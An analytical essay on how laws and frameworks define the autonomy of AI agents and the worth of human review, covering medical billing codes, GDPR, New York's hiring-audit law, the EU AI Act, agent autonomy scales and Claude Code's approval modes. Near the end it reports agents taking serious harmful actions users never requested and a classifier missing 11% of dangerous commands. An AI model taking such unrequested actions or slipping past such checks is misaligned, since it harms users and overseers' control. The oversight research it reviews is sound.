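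Utah does impose other controls. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report complaints and any harm it learns of, and lets the state end the arrangement at any time. Patients keep their right to sue. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors. The right to sue also doesn't settle whether a court would hold the agent to the standard of a careful doctor or treat it as a faulty product.

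Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. In October Utah approved three more programmes, including one for initial acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could eventually operate without human review too (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). When Doctronic renews a prescription, a clinician has already decided to prescribe the drug, so its results can't show that an agent is ready to make that decision itself.

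### What "autonomous" means for payment

The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use to bill for their work. Its guidance on describing AI in those codes, *CPT Appendix S*, sorts software by its output and the doctor's role.

| Category | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
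| Augmentative | A clinically meaningful score or classification | Uses it in caring for the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A specific diagnosis or recommended treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews performance and can intervene |

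Software counts as autonomous much earlier on this scale than on the driving scale. It is autonomous at Level I even though it can't act until a doctor agrees. By analogy, the refund agent would be autonomous even if it only drafted refunds, and letting it send them would move it to Level III. A company could therefore accurately describe the same product as autonomous when applying for a billing code and as an aid to clinicians when dealing with the FDA.

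The AMA revised the definitions in May 2026 after applicants and reviewers struggled with the boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative software, according to its *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. A panel reviews each application for a code, so the maker doesn't ultimately decide the category. The panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one when it introduced the system in 2021.

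Robeznieks writes in *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* that these categories create "a path to payment". The path is clearest for autonomous software. Existing billing codes usually cover the work when a doctor uses a risk score, but when software interprets an image alone, there may be no doctor's fee to include it in. Autonomous retinal screening has its own code, under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has paid a little under $50 a test.

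But a code doesn't guarantee payment. Most of the AI codes are temporary and meant for collecting data on new services. Discoveries in Health Policy (2022) found that Medicare listed one such code, for autonomous analysis of bone density and fractures, as "not payable" for hospital outpatients. Medicare has also paid separately for software that isn't autonomous. From late 2020, it temporarily paid hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using Viz.ai's triage software.

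### Which way makers lean

An assistive label has steadier advantages for a maker. The maker can often rely on stored images instead of a trial in clinics, and a doctor remains responsible for the final reading. At less than $50 a test, the maker of an autonomous product would need to sell a great many tests for separate payment to make up for a costlier trial and, if it follows IDx-DR's example, for accepting liability.

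Some makers choose autonomy anyway, probably because their customers have no specialist to assist. A family practice can't use software that helps a radiologist or eye doctor interpret an image, so an assistive version of IDx-DR would have had little value there. Doctronic likewise saves patients a visit only if no doctor has to review each renewal. A hospital's imaging department, by contrast, already pays radiologists to read scans, so assistive software fits the existing work.

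Payment may encourage a maker to claim autonomy, but these products suggest that the absence of a specialist matters more. Some medical companies therefore claim autonomy while others describe their products as assistive, whereas a carmaker can sell a supervised system to anyone with a driving licence. A hospital that buys assistive software to get through more scans with the same number of radiologists also has a reason to let them spend less time checking the output.

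## Laws on automated decisions: "solely", "substantially assist" and "preparatory"

Most AI agents do office work, so their closest legal precedents are laws on software that helps decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a job. A person usually approves the software's output, and the laws differ in how much legal effect they give that approval.

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for a job, and its hiring tool scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter looks over the top 20 names and confirms the list in a few minutes, and the company invites them to interview. Nobody opens the other 280 applications. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a similar tool that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and classes the evaluation of applicants as fully automated. Whether the company's decision about whom to interview also counts as automated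 depends on which law applies.

### "Solely": Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can then usually contest the result and have a human intervene.

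A company could try to avoid a law on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, says the qualification had "long been a concern". Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who confirms a list of 20 names in a few minutes may well fail that test. To establish this, an authority would have to find out what the recruiter read and how often they changed the list.

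The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took another approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first judgment on the scope of Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

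The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, gives two of its reasons. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, if Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA, people would lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score, because the bank would owe them that information but generally doesn't have it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

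Under this reasoning, what happens to low-ranked applicants matters more than the recruiter's signature. If an outside firm supplies the ranking and the company almost never interviews anyone below the top 20, the firm may be making automated decisions about the other 280. This test is better than the guidelines' test in one important respect, because it can be applied using the company's own records, without judging how much thought the recruiter gave the decision.

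However, the judgment gives no figure for "strongly", and a person may follow a ranking closely because it is usually right. The case also involved two companies, so it's less clear how the reasoning applies to an employer that builds its own tool. The court also did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption permits the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

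The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to present it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, keeping the word "solely". The proposal would also specify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposed changes to the GDPR were not yet law in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The member states' governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

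### How New York City narrowed "substantially assist"

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, seems to reach much further than laws that cover only "solely" automated decisions. It covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool.

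The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.979. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American employers watch for ratios below 0.8 because federal guidelines treat these as a possible sign of discrimination.

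In ordinary English, a ranking that cuts 300 applicants to 20 assists the recruiter substantially. The department's final rule gives the phrase a narrower meaning. A tool qualifies only if the employer uses its score, ranking or recommendation in one of three ways:

- as the only factor
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other
- to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement

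Suppose one employer gives the ranking 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, so it needs an audit. Another employer uses the same tool but gives the ranking 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it doesn't need one. Both might invite the same 20 people. A recruiter who just confirms the list is probably relying on the ranking alone, but the employer can say that the recruiter weighs everything in the file.

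The rule is clearer that decisions made before the final one count. An employer that uses a tool to screen CVs needs an audit even if people interview the remaining candidates and make the final choice.

The department revised the definition in December 2022 to give it "greater focus", after comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. The department doesn't say whose comments prompted the change. Those who commented on the revised version included Workday, which sells hiring software, and an association of human resources managers, according to the department's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The law firm Gibson Dunn also commented, and pointed out in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023) that employers apparently need no audit for a tool used in any other way. National Law Review called the definition narrow.

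### The search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits as job seekers would. A few months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of these employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City.

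| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer with no visible audit may not have broken the law, so the figures don't show that about 95% of employers did. It might not use a hiring tool at all, or it might use one and have decided that the ranking never outweighs its other criteria. It might also have hidden the audit deep in its website, be waiting for an auditor, or be ignoring the law. The public can't distinguish these cases from outside. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because it can't tell which employers the law covers.

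The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool fell outside the legal definition. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one employer's practice, though perhaps not as the city intended.

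Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would miss that threshold. Some auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, since it can help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and fines under the local law are only $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. These figures can't prove that employers held back bad results, and the sample consists mainly of firms that recruit Cornell graduates. But an employer that would rather not publish can give a lawful-sounding explanation, and under the final rule nobody outside the company can check it.

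DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. It had also found only one problem when it examined 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies.

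Better checking of published audits would still miss employers that never publish one. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could do more, because they would let an inspector see how a recruiter uses the ranking.

### California changed its scope and Colorado changed its duties

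California and Colorado both scaled back ambitious rules after industry opposition, but in different ways. California's privacy agency first proposed to cover technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. That draft would have covered the hiring tool even if the recruiter was diligent. Business groups objected to the draft's breadth and cost, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to limit it.

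The agency removed the phrase the next month. The rules it adopted later in 2025 cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. By January 2027, businesses that use covered technology for decisions such as hiring must, among other duties, tell people about it beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

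These conditions are stricter than the word "solely" suggests. A recruiter who confirms names without looking at the applications hasn't analysed anything, so the rules still cover the company. If the company gives the recruiter time to read the files, it reduces the risk and the rules no longer apply, which is reasonable. But the company decides for itself whether the recruiter's analysis is good enough, as New York's employers do with their weightings. California's separate rules on employment discrimination have applied since October 2025 to systems that merely "facilitate" a human decision. They would require the company to keep the hiring tool's data for four years, however carefully the recruiter worked.

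Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people's lives, including hiring. A system met this test if its output assisted the decision and could change it, so a hiring system could be covered even if a recruiter reviewed its output. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users had to assess each system's impact.

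The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when it passed in 2024, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. It drew industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, and the state's attorney general then said he wouldn't enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes a December 2025 federal executive order that singled out the law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

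On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, and requires transparency, documentation and some consumer rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. National Law Review paraphrases material influence as playing a meaningful role in the decision. A ranking that determines which applications a recruiter opens surely plays such a role, even if the recruiter is conscientious.

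Colorado therefore kept assistive tools in scope but made the duties lighter, while California kept heavier duties but exempted companies whose staff review the output properly. Colorado's choice has an advantage for the 280 rejected applicants, because the company would have to make some disclosures even if it hired a more careful recruiter. Those disclosures concern an "adverse outcome", which includes a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity. But telling applicants that a tool influenced the outcome protects them less than requiring the employer to look for discrimination in advance.

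### "Preparatory": the exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software first by its purpose, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the hiring examples below illustrate.

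| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Copying details from CVs into a standard form |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's written assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence them without proper human review | Checking whether a recruiter applied the same criteria all year |
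| It prepares for an assessment | Translating applications before the recruiter reads them |

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is also always high-risk if it performs *profiling*. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. Scoring applicants is clearly profiling, so the exemption doesn't cover the hiring tool, whatever the recruiter does. This holds even though the tool's maker might argue that its ranking is preparatory because a recruiter considers the list afterwards.

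According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use falls within Annex III, and a maker can't exempt a system simply by requiring a person to take part. The person's role matters only as evidence of what task the software performs. For example, if a recruiter has already written an assessment and the tool only tidies the prose, that order helps to show that the tool's task is minor.

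The draft also addresses a way of gaming the classification that particularly suits agents. A developer could split the hiring tool into one component that extracts data from CVs, another that compares the data with the job description and a third that sorts the results, then describe each as procedural. The Commission would assess them as one system if together they influence the decision, and the draft expressly applies this to AI agents that work through linked actions. A component is exempt from this approach only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the assessment of an individual case.

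Makers still apply the exemption themselves. The law firm Freshfields describes it as a way to "self-declare" that a system isn't high-risk. But a maker that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, give the document to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Act also provides for fines for makers that misclassify a system to avoid their duties.

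In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty as part of a package to simplify the Act. The final amendment, in force since July 2026, keeps the duty but simplifies the information that makers must supply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The same amendment postpones the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes, so nobody has yet seen how well the exemption works in practice.

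The register was worth keeping because it addresses part of the problem Wright and colleagues found in New York. An authority will have a list of makers that considered their systems exempt and can ask any of them why. The list will still omit makers that believe their products have no Annex III purpose. A general office assistant might never appear on it, even if recruiters routinely ask it to rank candidates, because classification follows the purpose the maker defines.

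### How much the recruiter's review should count

Whether these laws cover a hiring tool can depend on how the recruiter works. The table compares a recruiter who confirms the list in a few minutes with one who reads all 300 applications and treats the ranking as one consideration among several.

| Law | Confirms the list in minutes | Reads every application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered | Probably not covered, unless low-ranked applicants still almost never succeed |
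| New York City | Covered if the ranking outweighs every other factor | Not covered if another factor counts at least as much |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Not covered, if the recruiter understands the ranking and can depart from it |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

Under the first three laws, a company benefits from having a person review the output, so it matters whether such reviews work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that they have two faults. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to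 the official who makes the final decision. That official also takes the blame for mistakes, and so becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

An experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports the first claim. Showing people a score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions because participants anchored on the number. Better software may not help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI tool, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention. They benefited more from a lower-quality tool.

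Green's second claim is directly relevant to rules that set a law's scope. Under Article 22 or California's privacy rules, adding a reviewer can remove a company's duties. A weak review therefore does more damage there than under the EU AI Act, where human oversight of high-risk systems is an additional duty and can't replace the others. But the Act's overseers may be no better at catching errors than reviewers under the other laws.

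The reply is that these failures often come from bad working conditions, which an employer can change. People don't always defer to software, either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which Kentucky judges initially adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. This is evidence that the judges acted independently, but not that they made better decisions. The same work recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down. Reviewers also need enough time. At four minutes each, 300 applications take 20 hours to read, so a company that gives the recruiter half an hour can't credibly claim that anyone reviewed them all.

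Green's proposal allows for much of this reply. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The hiring company could gather such evidence with little effort by running a trial on applications it has already decided. It would move some strong applicants to the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiter still selects. None of the laws in the table makes the lighter treatment depend on the result of such a test.

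## Autonomy levels written for AI agents

Laws on automated decisions mostly have two categories, and a recruiter who glances at a ranking can fall into a different one from a recruiter who reads every application. Researchers have proposed finer scales for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels used for automated driving and adds three more scales. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses levels to divide liability between users and developers. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, grades what an agent can do separately from what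 the company lets it do.

| Proposal | What it grades | Scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L1 to L5 | Designing and certifying agents |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | A.0 to A.5, plus one scale for each of the others | Matching safeguards to kinds of agent |
| Interface | The user's control, the agent's range of functions and its access to tools | 1 to 5 | Dividing liability |
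| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission | C1 to C5 and A1 to A5 | Approving agents inside a company |

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They treat this as a design choice separate from capability. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a simple one that only does calculations may run unattended.

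| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans | Starting or approving each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback |
| L4 | Approver | Involves the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approving consequential actions |
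| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off switch |

Their examples, from June 2025, run from Microsoft Copilot at L1 to The AI Scientist, a program that carries out research projects, at L5.

Even when the refund agent only drafts refunds, it is at L4 on this scale, because the clerk has nothing to do but approve the payment. Letting it send refunds moves it to L5. A law that treats the drafting agent as a mere assistant would therefore apply the lighter rules to almost the whole scale.

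### A coding session, minute by minute

Suppose a programmer at the shop wants refunds above $200 to go to a manager, and uses a coding agent to make the change.

| Time | What the programmer does | What the agent does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Plans the change and asks where the code calculates refunds | Finds the file and explains it | L1 |
| 9:10 | Shares out the work, approves each of the agent's edits and rewrites two by hand | Proposes an edit, then waits | L2 |
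| 9:30 | Switches on automatic approval and stays to answer questions | Edits and tests without waiting, and asks whether the limit includes delivery charges | L3 |
| 9:45 | Leaves for a meeting | Works alone, but would stop before touching the live payment system | L3 by design, L4 in practice |
| 9:45, with all checks switched off | Leaves for the same meeting | Changes the live payment system too | Close to L5 |

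The model, the tools and the request stay the same all morning. At 9:30 one setting changes the agent's level. At 9:45 the agent loses the person who was answering its questions, but the software doesn't change. Because Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is designed, its official level arguably stays the same. SAE J3016 has the same gap, since a car's automation level doesn't change when the driver falls asleep.

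The names of the roles can also be misleading. At 9:10 the programmer approves every edit but isn't yet an "approver" in this scheme, because an approver no longer takes part in the planning.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut switches between such modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the old default, which required them to approve every action. In auto mode, separate software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In October the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.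 Users who had never chosen a setting moved up the autonomy scale because Anthropic changed the default.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products. Chat assistants mostly ranged from L1 to L3, but a single product could answer an ordinary question at L1 and run a long research task at L3 to L5. Browser agents, which click through websites for the user, were at L4 or L5. Business platforms were at L1 or L2 while a customer designed an agent and often at L3 to L5 once the agent was running. In HubSpot's product, for example, actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without approval.

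Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and developers' corrections, and didn't test how the products behaved. Feng helped to write the index, so it isn't an independent test of the scale. But the index shows that one label per product would be wrong much of the time. J3016 deals with a similar problem in cars by giving each feature its own level, though an agent's user can change the level halfway through a task.

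### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never operates above a stated level of autonomy. The body would run its own private tests and, if satisfied, certify that level as the agent's maximum when used with a particular model, set of tools and working environment.

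This would take the decision about an agent's level away from its maker, whereas makers of driving systems classify their own. It would also require a test that identifies the level, which the J3016 committee thought impossible for cars.

The proposed test is an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluators choose a pass mark, say 90% of a set of tasks, and first run the agent with no help. If it passes, it is L5. If it fails, a person approves or rejects its actions, as at L4. If it fails again, the person gives advice, as at L3, and so on until it passes. The agent's level is the one with the least human involvement at which it passes.

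This mixes autonomy with competence, which the scale is supposed to separate. A refund agent that pays the wrong customers without asking anyone would fail the first round. If it passed only after a person had corrected much of its work, it could receive a low autonomy level, even though it issues refunds on its own whenever nobody stops it. Evaluators would need to record separately how the agent behaves when it is wrong and unsupervised.

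Certificates would also be hard to keep up to date. If an agent gained a tool that can change a database, for instance, the developer would have to renew its certificate. Two thirds of the products in the index support a common standard for connecting outside tools, which means many customers could make a certificate obsolete in an afternoon by connecting a new tool. Certificates would suit an agent with a fixed set of tools better than a general assistant.

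Even an accurate certificate could make an agent at the top of the scale seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues consider an L5 agent that can earn money alone and an L4 agent that can do so after one approval. A safety test that measures only unaided success would rate the L4 agent as safer, even though a user can give that approval with a click.

### What a single autonomy level leaves out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale broadly follows the driving scale. At A.2 a person must stay engaged and be ready to take control, and at A.5 the system needs no oversight. But the levels don't match exactly. A Level 3 car performs the entire driving task while its automated system is on, whereas an A.3 agent still needs a person's input for critical decisions.

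They then add three scales. *Efficacy* is how much the agent can change its surroundings, *goal complexity* is how far it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. Together with the autonomy score, these make up the agent's profile.

| Scale | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A Waymo driverless car |
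|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can only move stones on a simulated board, while Claude can operate a computer. A rule that applied to systems at A.3 and above would cover both.

The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's possible effects with the kind of environment it works in: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where it affects the outside world only through people. The refund agent's payments don't fit these categories well, because money leaves the shop's account without a person carrying out the decision or the agent touching a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as rough guides that need refinement, and that need seems most urgent for software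 that acts directly on other software.

Usage data also support scoring autonomy and risk separately. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A group of actions that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's estimates, but the ordering is plausible.

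### What an agent can do and what a company permits

Zheng and colleagues object that scales modelled on driving tend to merge capability with permission. In a human organisation, someone may be able to do a job and still need approval to do it. In their framework, an agent's capability level sets only an upper limit. The company then considers the possible harm, whether it can reverse the agent's actions and who would be accountable, and lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable.

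The paper describes two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4) but runs under supervision (A3) because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. A person monitors the outcomes and approves consequential repairs.

The second system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company restricts it to advice (A2) because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well can't be undone. According to Zheng and colleagues, a mistake at this level is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch. But they also write that nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent source of truth. The restriction therefore leaves engineers to recognise bad advice using only their own judgement, which the experiments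 on radiologists and recruiters suggest a confident recommendation can weaken.

The separation is still useful to regulators, who could ask ExxonMobil for both levels and why they differ. A later change of settings from A2 to A3 would also be a recorded decision. But the company assigns both levels itself, so an outsider would have to trust its assessment or repeat it.

### Measuring autonomy from code and from use

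*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to grade agents without running them. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored each as low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how it coordinates several agents, how it involves people, and how well people can see what it is doing.

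Much of this depends on a few settings. One controls whether an agent seeks human input always, only at the end, or never. Another determines whether the agent's code runs in a sealed container or directly on the user's computer. Seven of the ten applications scored high for human involvement, which in this scheme means that agents never consult the user. Eight scored high for actions because they could run arbitrary code.

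The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least on actions, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to assess from the code. This is a problem because a regulator would probably care most about what an agent can do.

Agents may also get less oversight than their settings suggest. An AutoGen agent set to "always" seek input may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An application may have one agent that talks to a person while several others work unseen. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever writes the defaults has considerable influence over how much supervision agents get.

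Other researchers measure autonomy by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. In one scale that Cihon and colleagues list, level 4 means work that would take a person a day, and level 5 means weeks or months. OpenAI's research agents, which can finish well-defined tasks of a few days, would be near the top of that scale no matter how closely people supervised them. The measure is useful for tracking capability, but a legal threshold based on it would cover more products with each new model, regardless of what role their users had.

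Usage data better reflect what people actually do. In the study that found experienced users approving less and interrupting more, Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and the tasks they chose mattered as well as the technology.

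On the public interface, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so there was less supervision where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic couldn't see whether its customers reviewed the results later in their own systems. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the figures may be quite different for other uses, such as a shop's refund desk.

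### How much approval steps catch

Figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 give reason for caution about relying on user approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They seem to engage far more with a plan, which explains what the agent is about to do, than with repeated requests to run commands.

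In one experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though the command would never run.

| | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

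The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The software's rate stayed flat.

The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs, so they may have been more careless than programmers are with their own files. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent run for longer. But the gap is wide enough that fairly large errors wouldn't reverse it.

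Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people who choose different modes may also give the agent different work.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that automatic checks are better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against deliberate attacks. For example, a harmless-looking instruction to install a package could hide a malicious program. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

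If these results hold up, a scope rule that counts approvals would classify the manual mode as assistance and the automatic mode as autonomy. It would then impose lighter duties on the manual mode, which let through far more dangerous commands.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

J3016 can separate Level 2 from Level 3 because driving is one task with six known parts. But an agent's task is whatever its user asks for. At 9:30 the coding agent is doing the entire task if the task is to edit and test some code, but only part of it if the task includes deciding how large a refund needs a manager's approval. Two companies could therefore describe the same session differently and both be right.

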